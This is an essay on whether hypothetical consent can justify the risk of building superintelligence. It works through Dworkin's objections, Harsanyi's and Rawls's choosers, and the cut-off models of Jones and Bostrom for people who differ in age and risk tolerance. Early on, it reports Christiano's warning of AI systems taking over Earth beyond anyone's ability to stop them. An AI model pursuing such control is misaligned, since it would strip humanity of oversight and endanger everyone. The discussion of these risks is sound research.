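# Hypothetical consent to AI risk when people differ in risk tolerance and in what they stand to gain

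## Hypothetical consent and the person it imagines

Hypothetical consent is agreement that people have not given but supposedly would give under stated conditions, such as being informed and rational. Philosophers have long used the idea to defend the authority of governments. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes argued that people living without a state would find it rational to authorise a ruler. More recently the idea has entered the debate over superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Some who favour building superintelligence concede that the attempt could kill everyone, but argue that a sensible person would take the chance for a longer and richer life. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. These arguments usually imagine one representative person, often an average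 one, whose choice stands for everybody's, but the people who would bear the risk differ in age, health, prospects and willingness to gamble.

### Actual, tacit and hypothetical consent

A patient who signs a form before an operation consents expressly. Tacit consent is also actual consent, but a person gives it through conduct, such as accepting the benefits of an arrangement. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, warns against confusing hypothetical consent with either, and gives a borderline case. Someone who agrees to drive a friend to the airport if the friend's car is still at the garage has actually consented, though the circumstances are hypothetical and the drive may never happen. In hypothetical consent, no one actually agrees to anything. A theorist describes idealised people in an idealised situation, works out what they would agree to, and offers the result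 as a justification for how to treat actual people.

Stark distinguishes theorists who build moral requirements into the imagined situation, as John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon do, from those who idealise only the choosers' reasoning and information, as Hobbes and David Gauthier do. The simplest defence of AI risk is of the second kind, since it assumes only self-interested people who know the odds and reason well. On Stark's account, idealising is meant to remove the influence of irrelevant factors, but a theorist who idealises too far ends up with rules that no longer apply to real people. Much of the difficulty with AI risk is in deciding whether a person's age, or her dislike of gambling, is an irrelevant factor.

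Defenders of hypothetical consent turn to it because they cannot get actual consent. One patient can refuse a risky operation while another accepts it, but a catastrophe from superintelligence would fall on everyone at once, so nobody can decline the risk alone. Someone who has never used a chatbot bears it as fully as the engineer who trains the model. Tacit consent gives little help, because accepting a benefit is weak evidence of agreeing to a danger that would have remained if the benefit were refused. Express consent fails because requiring all eight billion people to agree would give each of them a veto, and infants cannot answer at all. Holding back raises the same problem, because if superintelligence really would cure the diseases of old age, people who want it and do not get it suffer a loss they never agreed to.

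Some AI researchers think the danger is high enough to make the question pressing. Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would run affairs on Earth as humans now do, and that nobody could stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). In a podcast interview the following week, he put the risk nearer 10% than 1% over the next year, and significantly higher if developers go at full speed without precautions (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

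Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade", according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Christiano's and Hubinger's figures measure different things, because Christiano's is for a takeover, which might leave survivors, and covers a year rather than a decade. The two figures also don't represent a consensus. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the group AI Impacts, which Nolan also cites, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%.

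Hubinger was responding to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic with the accusation that Nolan uses as a title. Accusing someone of gambling with other people's lives is partly a complaint that nobody asked those people. Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's, said that companies build what they fear because of commercial pressure and worry about less responsible competitors. Hypothetical consent concerns whether anyone could justify the risk to the people exposed to it, rather than the companies' motives.

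### Dworkin's objection and the usual reply

In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejected the inference that people are bound by an agreement because they would have made it. He was criticizing Rawls, whose theory of justice appeals to a contract that nobody ever made. Dworkin observed that an actual contract is itself a reason to enforce its terms, and can bind even someone who misjudged his own interest in making it. A hypothetical contract, which he called "no contract at all", has no such force.

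Dworkin described two poker players who discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he knows he is about to win. Before the deal, he would surely have accepted a rule that such hands be thrown in, but Dworkin thought that this fact adds nothing of substance. Mentioning it is a vivid way of claiming that the rule is so obviously fair that only someone with an immediate contrary interest could object.

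Dworkin imagines a man who owns a painting but does not know its worth. On Monday he would have sold it for $100. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. No court could fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Dworkin argues that a bargain can be in someone's interest given what he knew beforehand, without this being a good reason to force it on him once he knows more.

Dworkin did allow an exception. A doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think that he would want a transfusion. That belief helps to justify the transfusion even if the man later condemns it, perhaps because he has undergone a religious conversion. The patient was already disposed to agree when the doctor made the decision, and in the circumstances he was actually in, so he lost nothing by not being asked.

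The usual reply grants Dworkin most of this but keeps the method. Stark agrees that hypothetical consent cannot license coercion. A person who weeds a neighbour's garden unasked cannot then force the neighbour to pay $25 on the ground that the neighbour would have agreed to the price. But she argues that the proper use of hypothetical consent is to show that a principle is legitimate because ideal choosers would pick it. A separate argument is needed to show that anyone has a duty to obey the principle or that the state may enforce it. Fox (2014), in *Party to the Hypothetical Contract*, describes contract theorists since Dworkin as having concentrated on this purely justificatory use. On such a reading, "people would agree to the risk" means that one could defend the risk to each person with reasons that the person ought to accept, not that anyone has given up a right to complain.

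It is doubtful how much Stark's distinction between legitimacy and enforcement helps a defender of AI risk. A principle of taxation can be legitimate before any authority has earned the right to enforce it. A shared risk does not allow this separation, because building the dangerous system already imposes the risk, leaving no later stage at which a person could accept the reasoning but decline to take part.

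The transfusion looks like a better model, but a demanding one. The doctor's belief is about this particular patient. If the man carried a card refusing blood, the doctor could not justify the transfusion by what most patients want. A defender who relies on the exception therefore has to be right about each person, including the unusually cautious. The defender can instead appeal to what some idealised chooser would accept, which covers everybody. But then the poker case applies, and the justification depends on whatever independent reasons there are for thinking the gamble fair.

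### One chooser for everybody

The economist John Harsanyi was one of the two theorists who did most to shape the idea of the idealised chooser. In *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953), he wanted to make judgments about society impartial. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, explain the idea with a poor man who recommends an income distribution that favours the poor. An onlooker cannot tell whether he is being fair or self-serving. The onlooker would not have this doubt if the man did not know his place in the income distribution, or anything else about himself that might sway him. Harsanyi gave such a chooser an equal chance of being anyone in society. In the later, fully worked-out version, the chooser who imagines being a particular person also takes on that person's preferences.

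Harsanyi then assumed that the chooser follows expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, which values a gamble by adding up the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For a society of *n* people, the chooser must rank any policy *p* by

W(*p*) = (1/*n*) × [U₁(*p*) + U₂(*p*) + … + Uₙ(*p*)],

where Uᵢ(*p*) is the utility that person *i* can expect under the policy. One individual's prudent bet becomes a rule for society: pick the policy with the highest average. Suppose that building superintelligence would raise one person's expected utility by 5 units and a second person's by 1, and would lower a third person's by 2. The average goes up by 4/3, so the chooser says build. The third person's objection enters the sum and the others outweigh it. (The sum also presumes that one can measure different people's utilities on a common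 scale, which is a controversial thing to presume.)

Each person's utility can reflect that person's own caution. But the chooser also faces a lottery over who he will turn out to be, and he needs his own attitude to that risk. Mongin and Pivato credit Pattanaik with noticing in 1968 that Harsanyi's axioms implicitly fix this attitude. Because attitudes to risk are purely subjective, another equally impartial chooser could have a different one and rank the policies differently.

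In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) recounts Rawls's accusation that utilitarians apply the principle of rational choice for one person to a whole society, as if a loss to one person and a gain to another were like a bad year and a good year in a single life. In Rawls's own thought experiment, the original position, people choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their talents, tastes or social position. Rawls did not let them assume an equal chance of being anyone. He argued that they would choose the principles that make the worst position they might occupy as good as possible.

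The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* stresses that Rawls conceived the original position as a general agreement among members of a society, not as one person's judgment. This is a fair account of what he intended. But people who know nothing that distinguishes them from one another have nothing to bargain over. They have the same information and reason in the same way, so any one of them, picked at random, would reach the same conclusion as the rest, as Rawls accepted in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

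Harsanyi averaged people's differences and Rawls had his parties forget them, though it is disputed whether they should forget even their own taste for risk. Dworkin mentions in passing some critics who thought that only people "conservative by temperament" would choose Rawls's principles, and that natural gamblers would not. He sets their point aside because his own objection is different, but it is hard to set aside when the choice is whether to stake everyone's life.

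### Ada, Ben and Cleo

People who share a risk can differ in their stakes, risk attitudes and beliefs. A person's stakes are what she would gain if advanced AI goes well and lose if it goes badly, compared with life without it. Her risk attitude is how willing she is to accept a chance of a bad outcome for a chance of a better one, with stakes and probabilities held fixed. Her beliefs are the probabilities she assigns to these outcomes.

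Beliefs about AI vary widely. Researchers' estimates of the odds of catastrophe run to 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Mongin and Pivato explain that economists distinguish gambles like roulette, where everyone works with the same given probabilities, from gambles like a horse race, where each bettor brings his own. Superintelligence is much more like the horse race. The rest of this report nevertheless assumes, unless stated otherwise, that everybody holds the same probabilities. The assumption is false, but it favours the argument from consent because it removes a large source of disagreement. It also means that a defender of the argument cannot dismiss the remaining disagreement as ignorance of the odds.

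A defender of hypothetical consent also cannot dismiss caution about risk as irrational. Weithman explains the philosopher Lara Buchak's decision theory through a choice between two acts. The first has an excellent best outcome and a poor worst one, while the second has a less impressive best outcome but a much better worst one. The first may have higher expected utility, but Buchak holds that a rational person may still turn it down, because rational people can differ in how much weight they give to the chance of doing better than the minimum. Expected utility theory also leaves room for caution, since it allows people to value each extra year or dollar less than the one before. On both theories, knowing that a person is informed and rational is not enough to tell whether she would take the bet.

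Three imagined people help separate differences in stakes from differences in risk attitude. Ada is 85, has about 6 years left, and is neutral about risk, so she judges a gamble only by its average result. Ben is also risk-neutral, but he is 20 and has about 60 years left, so he differs from Ada only in his stakes. Cleo differs from Ben only in her attitude to risk. She is strongly risk-averse, so she prefers a sure thing to a gamble with the same average result, and often to one with a better average.

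A crude calculation shows roughly how far apart they are. Suppose that success would give each of them 100 more years, that failure would kill everyone at once, and that they care only about years of life. Ben would give up 60 safe years for a chance of 100. His cut-off, the highest risk of catastrophe at which he would still prefer that AI be developed, is 40%, because a 60% chance of 100 years averages 60 years. Ada would give up only 6 years, so her cut-off is 94%. Cleo's is lower than Ben's, and how much lower depends on how risk-averse she is. At a 50% risk, Ada wants AI developed but Ben does not. At 10%, both want it, but Cleo may still refuse.

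The poker player objects because he can see that he holds the winning cards. But Cleo is in the same position as Ben and refuses because she does not want to gamble, so her answer cannot be discounted as self-serving. Ada's case is also awkward, because she has little to lose and Ben and Cleo would bear the risk she finds acceptable too.

A disagreement like theirs may defeat the claim that "people would agree", depending in part on whether "people" means every person, most people, or one imagined person who stands in for everyone.

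## Economic models: how risk aversion changes the acceptable risk

Ada, Ben and Cleo cared only about years of life. People also hope that AI will make them richer, and economists have a standard way of weighing extra income against a chance of death. The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied it to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), a working paper that was published in a journal in 2024. He supposes that AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but might, in a single event, kill everyone. He then calculates the largest chance of extinction that a planner choosing for all of society should accept. If growth is the only benefit, this limit ranges from 2% to 35%, depending only on how fast extra consumption loses its value.

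### The cut-off formula

Write V₀ for the lifetime utility that people can expect without AI, and V₁ for what they can expect with it if no catastrophe happens. Death counts as zero. If the probability of catastrophe is δ, building AI is worth (1 − δ) × V₁, and the planner builds it when this is more than V₀. The cut-off risk is the δ at which the two are equal:

δ* = 1 − V₀/V₁.

If success made a lifetime 25% better, for example, the cut-off would be 1 − 1/1.25, or 20%.

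To fill in V₀ and V₁, Jones takes the utility of a year to depend on consumption, *c*, which is roughly what a person spends in it. He uses a function common in macroeconomics:

u(*c*) = ū + *c*^(1−γ)/(1−γ).

γ (gamma) is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. The higher it is, the faster each extra dollar loses its value, and the less risk a person will take to get rich. When γ equals 1, a logarithm replaces the second term, so that u(*c*) = ū + log *c*. The constant ū sets how good it is to be alive at all. Jones chooses ū so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. He bases this ratio on US figures. A 40-year-old's life is typically valued at $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years, while average consumption is about $40,000 a year.

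If *c* = 1 is today's average American consumption, then at γ = 2 the function is 7 − 1/*c*. Life today has a utility of 6. Doubling consumption raises utility to 6.5 and a tenfold increase raises it to 6.9, but it never exceeds 7, however high consumption rises. Economists call such a utility function bounded, and every γ above 1 gives one. The logarithmic function has no upper limit. A tenfold increase in consumption raises utility from 6 to 8.3, and each further tenfold increase adds another 2.3.

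Suppose γ = 2. Jones's planner discounts the future by 1% a year, and ordinary deaths take off another 1%, so a constant utility of 7 forever would be worth 7/0.02 = 350. The planner's actual utility falls short of 7 by 1/*c*, which shrinks as people get richer. Over time, this shortfall adds up to 25 without AI and 8.3 with it, so V₀ is 325, V₁ is 341.7, and the cut-off is 4.9%. Even if AI brought infinite consumption on its first day, V₁ would be 350 and the cut-off only 7.1%. With 10% growth, the cut-off is 1.9% at γ = 3 and 35% at γ = 1.01, which is close to logarithmic utility.

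A simpler version of the model helps explain why the logarithmic planner accepts so much risk. The planner chooses how many years to run the AI, and each year brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction. Another year is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption, where ten is the ratio of growth to risk. A year of life is initially worth six years' consumption, and its value rises as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, consumption has to grow 55-fold before that value reaches ten, which takes 40 years and brings the accumulated risk to one in three. With γ = 2, consumption has to grow by only 57%, so the planner stops after four and a half years, at an accumulated risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, the ratio is five, which is below the initial value of life, so neither planner ever switches the AI on.

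This version leaves out growth that would happen without AI. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added ordinary growth of 2% a year. For the planner with nearly logarithmic utility facing a 1% annual risk, the best length of time to run AI fell from 37 years to 15.

### Longer lives

The cautious planner accepts much more risk if AI also makes people live longer. Jones considers a success that halves the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The cut-off for acceptable risk then rises from 4.9% to 29.0% at γ = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% at γ = 3. Jones explains that longer lives and the risk of extinction come "in the same units". A person risks losing years of life to gain more of them, so the falling value of extra consumption hardly matters.

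Summaries of these results differ slightly, but by far less than the effect of γ. In a talk in July 2025, Jones gave the logarithmic cut-off as 33%, which matches the simpler version of the model. He put the cut-off for γ of 2 or 3 at "2% or less" and the one with halved mortality at 25%. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an interview with him from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, the gain in life expectancy raises the cut-off from 4% to 25% or more.

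### A population in place of the planner

The analysis so far assumes that everyone has the same γ. Jones remarks that people with different incomes or different values of γ will feel very differently about AI. His formula also works for a single person if the 1% discount represents her own impatience. We can therefore replace the planner with a population and ask how much risk each person would accept. The table applies his formula and his other assumptions to five values of γ. Jones reports results for 1.01, 2 and 3, and the other two rows extend them.

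| γ | Cut-off if AI raises growth only | Accepts 1%? | Accepts 5%? | Accepts 20%? | Cut-off if AI also halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | yes | yes | yes | 57.2% |
| 1.5 | 10.3% | yes | yes | no | 33.7% |
| 2 | 4.9% | yes | no | no | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | yes | no | no | 26.5% |
| 5 | 0.6% | no | no | no | 25.5% |

If growth is the only benefit, only people whose γ is below about 1.2 accept a 20% risk. The cutoff is about 2 for a 5% risk and about 4 for a 1% risk. If people's γ were spread evenly between 1 and 3, all of them would accept a 1% risk, about half would accept 5%, and about a tenth would accept 20%. The even spread is hypothetical, and the survey evidence discussed later gives a better idea of the real one.

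A planner who added up these people's utilities, as Harsanyi's impartial chooser would, could make a choice that most of them reject. If a dollar today counts the same whoever receives it, building AI raises the total up to a risk of about 9%. At a risk of 8%, the planner would therefore build it, although about two-thirds of the population would rather not. This is because the people with γ near 1 expect such large gains that their utilities outweigh everyone else's.

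The cut-off also depends on income. At γ = 2, it is 10% for someone who lives on half the American average, about $20,000 a year, and 2.4% for someone on twice the average. In the SIEPR interview, Jones suggests that poorer countries may for this reason tolerate more risk than the United States. But the calculation assumes 10% growth for both people. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in the thread *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, called it "laughably naïve" to assume that AI would benefit everyone uniformly. This objection matters for consent because a person whose income would grow at 2% either way, and who would live no longer, gains nothing from the gamble, so her cut-off is zero whatever her risk tolerance.

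If AI halves mortality, hypothetical consent is much easier to defend. As the last column suggests, the cut-off never drops below 25%, however high γ goes. Discounted at Jones's rates, a life is worth 50 years without AI and 66.7 years with it. Since 50 is three-quarters of 66.7, someone who places no value on extra consumption breaks even at a 25% risk. At a 20% risk, everyone in the table would therefore accept, whatever their γ, so a single imagined person can speak for the rest.

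This agreement depends on assumptions that may not fit everyone. Someone who discounts the future at 3% a year instead of 1% has a cut-off of about 18% at γ = 2, and so refuses. The model also gives everyone the same death rate at every age, so nobody in it resembles Ada or Ben. And γ applies only to consumption. Apart from discounting, everyone in the model is neutral about gambles with years of life, whereas Cleo dislikes them. So Jones's result holds across all levels of caution about money, but it leaves out caution about survival, which matters most when the benefit is a longer life. Bostrom's model, which comes next, allows for people like Cleo.

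### Extinction, and the people who decide

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner 2026) reports a similar calculation with growth of up to 40% a year. At a 3% discount rate, a planner with logarithmic utility (γ = 1) would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction in exchange for 30% annual growth. The acceptable chance falls to 0.28% at γ = 1.5 and to about 0.001% at γ = 2.

That last figure is thousands of times lower than Jones's 4.9%, but risk aversion explains little of the gap. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the level at which life would be no better than death. This ratio seems to come from dividing average income in dollars by a floor of one dollar a year. At γ = 2, it makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Jones's figures are the better guide because he bases the value of life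 on amounts that governments use.

Economists usually treat a 10% chance that everyone dies like any other 10% chance of dying. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) doubt that people see it that way. When one person dies, she may leave children, and so may think of her death as a loss that the family can survive, but nobody's descendants survive extinction. In their model, a purely selfish person discounts the future by her own death rate plus the extinction rate, and does not care whether she dies individually or in an extinction. For someone who cares about a family line of constant size, births make up for deaths, so only the extinction rate remains.

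This weakens the argument from longer lives. Jones's bold cut-offs depend on one person's extra years compensating for everybody's possible death. A parent who cares mainly about her family line gains much less from halved mortality than a selfish person does, and she stands to lose more. Jones grants that many people feel the two risks are different and that accounting for this could lower the cut-offs, though it is hard to say how far. Growiec and Prettner suggest that any extra fear of extinction would add to the rate at which society discounts the future, and they try several rates. This does not work for an immediate, one-time risk. In their results for γ = 2 and growth of 30%, raising the discount rate from 0.2% to 5% makes the tolerated risk about six times higher, so a society more afraid of extinction would accept a higher risk of it.

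They also expect a few people, such as political leaders and the heads of AI companies, to make the choice. Judging from these people's public appearances and careers, they think the group is exceptionally tolerant of risk. "Humanity as a whole" would then act as if it were much more tolerant of risk than the average person. Jones has raised the same possibility, telling SIEPR that entrepreneurs "may not have the average person's risk tolerance". If he is right, the gap is wide, since an entrepreneur with nearly logarithmic utility would accept a 35% risk for growth alone, seven times what someone at γ = 2 would accept.

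Neither Jones nor Growiec and Prettner have measured anyone's risk tolerance here. Growiec and Prettner allow that leaders may feel forced into the gamble by rivals, in which case their conduct shows little about how willing they would be to take it otherwise. But even as a conjecture, the worry is serious for the argument from consent, because a company head who sincerely asks what a sensible person would accept may well picture someone like himself.

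### From welfare to consent

These models judge welfare rather than consent, by adding up expected utility and finding the option with the higher total. SIEPR reports Jones's caution that his results are neither predictive nor prescriptive. To conclude from a favourable total that people would agree, a defender must also assume that each person's own cut-off is above the actual risk and that each would agree to any gamble that raises her expected utility. Both assumptions can fail.

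The first half fails whenever the planner's total is positive even though some people expect to lose, as in the 8% example. The total can also include people who will never be asked, as in Jones's model, where the planner counts everyone who will ever be born. When Jones gives the future more weight and assumes that AI brings both infinite consumption and halved mortality, the cut-off at γ = 3 rises from 27% to 91%. Longer lives with an unchanged birth rate make the population grow faster, and this growth is largely why the planner accepts the gamble. A living person with the same γ who cared only about her own life would not accept a risk near 91% for that reason. A total that depends on unborn people may be a good reason to build AI, if one accepts that way of counting, but it is not evidence of what living people would agree to.

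Someone who prefers AI at a 1% risk to no AI may still insist on a smaller risk first if one is achievable. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes AI will arrive and calculates how much of its income a society should spend on making it safer. He values a life at $10 million, so a person should be willing to pay 1% of that, or $100,000, to avoid a 1% chance of death. That is more than a year's output per head in the United States. He then allows for the possibility that safety spending is not very effective. His baseline case has a 1% risk of extinction over the coming decade. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of national income each year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

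The baseline counts only people alive today. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the average best share was 8.1%. In a third of the runs the best share was zero, mostly because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. The result therefore depends on facts that nobody knows well, above all how much spending reduces the risk. It also depends on the value placed on a life. The best share is 8.3% if a life is worth $5 million and 20.2% if it is worth $15 million. Jones again uses one representative person, but people who value their lives differently would disagree about how much to spend as well as how much risk to accept.

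Even so, the calculation changes what a hypothetical party would be agreeing to. A patient who accepts an operation with a 1% chance of death has not agreed to let the surgeon skip a precaution that would cut the risk to 0.67%. Jones adds that AI companies impose costs on outsiders that they do not bear, and that without intervention the outcome is almost certainly inefficient, meaning that another arrangement would make some people better off and nobody worse off. Someone at γ = 2, whose cut-off is 4.9%, could therefore prefer AI at a 1% risk to no AI and still refuse the terms on which companies are building it.

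## Life-expectancy models: age, health and the choice between now and later

Jones gave everybody the same death rate, so his model cannot show how age or illness changes the risk a person would accept. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) can show this because it leaves money aside and counts years of life. The paper responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Bostrom writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because ageing and disease will kill most people now alive within a few decades.

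Bostrom therefore compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass, and thinks Russian roulette is the wrong comparison. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live a few more months, with a small risk of death each day that adds up over time. The operation carries a much larger immediate risk, but gives her many healthy years if she survives. Whether she should have it, and when, depends on how she feels about risk, how much she cares about distant years, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available.

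He adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and that the best time to launch superintelligence differs from person to person. He does not claim that people have agreed to the risk or would agree to it, so anyone who uses the surgery comparison to defend hypothetical consent has to argue separately that people would agree.

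### One average patient

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth minus its median age. If the launch goes well, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live about 1,400 more years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

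(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below 97%. This is Jones's cut-off formula with years in place of utility. If success added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left in place of 40, the cut-off would be 33%.

The table compares this average person with people who have as many years left as Ada, who is 85, and as Ben and Cleo, who are 20. The 97% and 33% figures are Bostrom's, and the rest are illustrations that use his formulas.

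| What success brings and how the person values it | 6 years left (Ada's age) | 40 years left (Bostrom's average) | 60 years left (Ben's and Cleo's age) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years, all counting equally | 99.6% | 97% | 96% |
| 20 extra years, all counting equally | 77% | 33% | 25% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 84% | 44% | 34% |
| 1,400 years, curvature 0.26 | 98% | 93% | 90% |
| 1,400 years, curvature 0.9 | 42% | 30% | 27% |

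In the first row, the gain is so large that someone with 6 years to lose would accept almost the same risk as someone with 60, so one hypothetical person can represent everyone. With a gain of only 20 years, Ada would accept a risk of up to 77% and Ben no more than 25%, so the average person's limit of 33% represents neither of them well.

Impatience has a similar effect. At a discount rate of 3%, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as this year. The 1,400 years shrink to the equivalent of about 33 years lived now, the average person's 40 years shrink to 18, and the cut-off falls from 97% to 44%. Bostrom also considers the case where life after success is better as well as longer. If it is twice as good, the cut-off rises to 72%.

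Bostrom represents risk aversion with a curvature parameter, *c*. A person with curvature *c* values *x* years of life in proportion to *x*^(1−*c*), so each extra year adds less than the one before. (Jones's γ did the same for money.) Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. He uses a curvature of 0.26, with 0.15 and 0.35 as the low and high cases, based on health economists' estimates from people's choices about length of life. When discounting and a doubled quality of life are already included, a curvature of 0.26 lowers the cut-off from 72% to 61%.

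But a curvature of 0.26 probably does not capture how most people feel about dying tomorrow. Someone with that curvature would refuse the coin toss, but would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double her remaining years. A person who would accept at most about a 7% chance of death for the same gain has a curvature of 0.9, which is far above the published estimates but hardly eccentric. If Cleo has this attitude, her cut-off for 1,400 years is 27%, and the cut-off for someone of Ada's age with the same attitude is 42%. So a 54-year difference in remaining life changes the cut-off by 15 points, while the difference in attitude between Cleo and Ben, who are the same age, changes it by 69.

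Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion does not radically alter the picture, which is fair for the range he tries. But if the curvature is 0.9 and his other assumptions stay the same, the average person's cut-off falls from 61% to 12%. At a curvature of 1 or more, his formula implies that no number of extra years makes up for any chance of immediate death, however small.

### Launching now or launching later

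Even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, Bostrom observes, after a very long delay. The practical choice is then between a riskier launch soon and a safer one later. In his timing model, safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying at the ordinary rate. If all years count equally, the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

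(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying now, *m*₁ is her yearly chance of dying after a success, and *r* is the rate at which safety work lowers the risk. Roughly speaking, another year's wait is worthwhile as long as safety work removes more risk during the year than the person runs of dying in it.

The average person in the model has a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk annually, she should launch once the risk is down to 19%. She would wait eight months if the risk starts at 20% and a little over nine years if it starts at 50%. In the later tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, discounting at 3% lengthens these delays to 2.6 and 11.3 years. If life after success is also twice as good, she launches at once from a 20% risk and after 6.7 years from 50%. Adding a curvature of 0.26 to her utility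 function changes the delays to 1.1 and 8.4 years. In all of these cases she launches at a risk between 15% and 25%.

Ada and Ben would both accept almost any risk if the choice were to launch now or never, but they disagree sharply about when to launch. Ada has roughly a one-in-six chance of dying each year, so the formula gives her a threshold of 61%. Ben's threshold is practically zero. The 1,400-year life expectancy after success is based on the death rate of healthy people his age, so he already has the low death rate that success is supposed to bring. He loses almost nothing by waiting, and the launch gets a little safer every year, so he waits until his own death rate has risen enough to matter, probably in his forties. If both discount at 3% and expect life after success to be twice as good, Ben launches when the risk falls to 11% and Ada when it falls to 60%. The heart patient is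 a good model for Ada, but Ben is more like a healthy man urged to have a bypass today because his heart will fail in old age.

Suppose a launch now carries a 20% risk and a launch in ten years carries 5%. Launching now gives anybody an 80% chance of reaching the long life. Waiting gives a 95% chance to those still alive in ten years. Anyone whose chance of surviving the decade is below 84% does better with a launch now. In the United States, people reach that point in roughly their mid-sixties, and in longer-lived countries somewhat later. If the launch waits, Ben has about a 94% chance of reaching the long life, while Ada's chance is well under half.

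Most people alive are much younger than 65 and would do better to wait. Yet Bostrom's average person would do better to launch now, because a constant 2.5% annual risk of death leaves her only a 78% chance of surviving the decade. This happens because the model represents a whole population as one person. Bostrom chooses the rate so that she has 40 years left on average, but real people with 40 years left are very unlikely to die in the next ten. He also reports that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population a year and a third of the rate in his model. At 0.8%, the best delay from a starting risk of 20% is about eleven years instead of eight months. The true best delay is somewhat shorter, since people now alive will die at a rising rate as they age. In the ten-year example, about 8% of people would die while waiting, so about 87% of those now alive could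 expect to reach the long life, compared with 80% if the launch goes ahead now. Waiting is then better in total as well as for most people.

Bostrom has a more elaborate model in which safety work speeds up once researchers can study a system that is ready to launch, and slows again when they have solved the easier problems. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing before using it. In one scenario, the system is ready today, its initial risk is 50%, and people discount the future at 3% a year. The best pause is 1.3 years. If medicine had already cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 years if the discount rate were 1.5% instead. With an initial risk of 80%, the three pauses are 6.3, 18 and 34 years.

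He presents this fall in mortality as a possible result of a breakthrough against ageing. Ben already has this lower mortality, at least for the next couple of decades. The long pauses are therefore a reasonable first estimate of what suits a healthy young adult, and the short ones suit people whose death rate is well above the present average.

All these delays depend on how quickly safety work lowers the risk, and the economist Li Gan points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that nobody has measured this. If ten more years brought the risk down only from 20% to 18%, waiting would benefit only people with at least about a 98% chance of surviving the decade, roughly those under 40. Ben and Ada would still disagree, but far more people would be on Ada's side.

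Gan also separates the danger of each step to a more powerful system from the danger of having a powerful system in operation, which continues for as long as it runs. The two kinds affect the young and the old differently. If AI brought a 0.5% risk of catastrophe every year, the risk would add up to about 26% over Ben's 60 years and about 3% over Ada's 6 years. If AI did nothing to lengthen their lives, this would shorten Ben's life expectancy by about eight years and Ada's by about a month. Success would also be worth less than it seems, because the same yearly risk would shorten the 1,400 years to about 175.

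### Illness, poverty and family

Illness can also leave a person with a short future. A 30-year-old with a terminal illness has as little to lose from an early launch as Ada does, and as much reason to fear that a later one will come too late. Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable. Poverty matters because a person whose life is hard gives up less if the launch fails. If Ben rated his present life only half as good as life after success, his cut-off for 20 extra years would rise from 25% to about 63%.

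Bostrom finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries, although poor countries' populations are younger, which narrows the gap. They therefore have less reason to wait. His argument assumes, as Jones's did, that they would share in the benefits.

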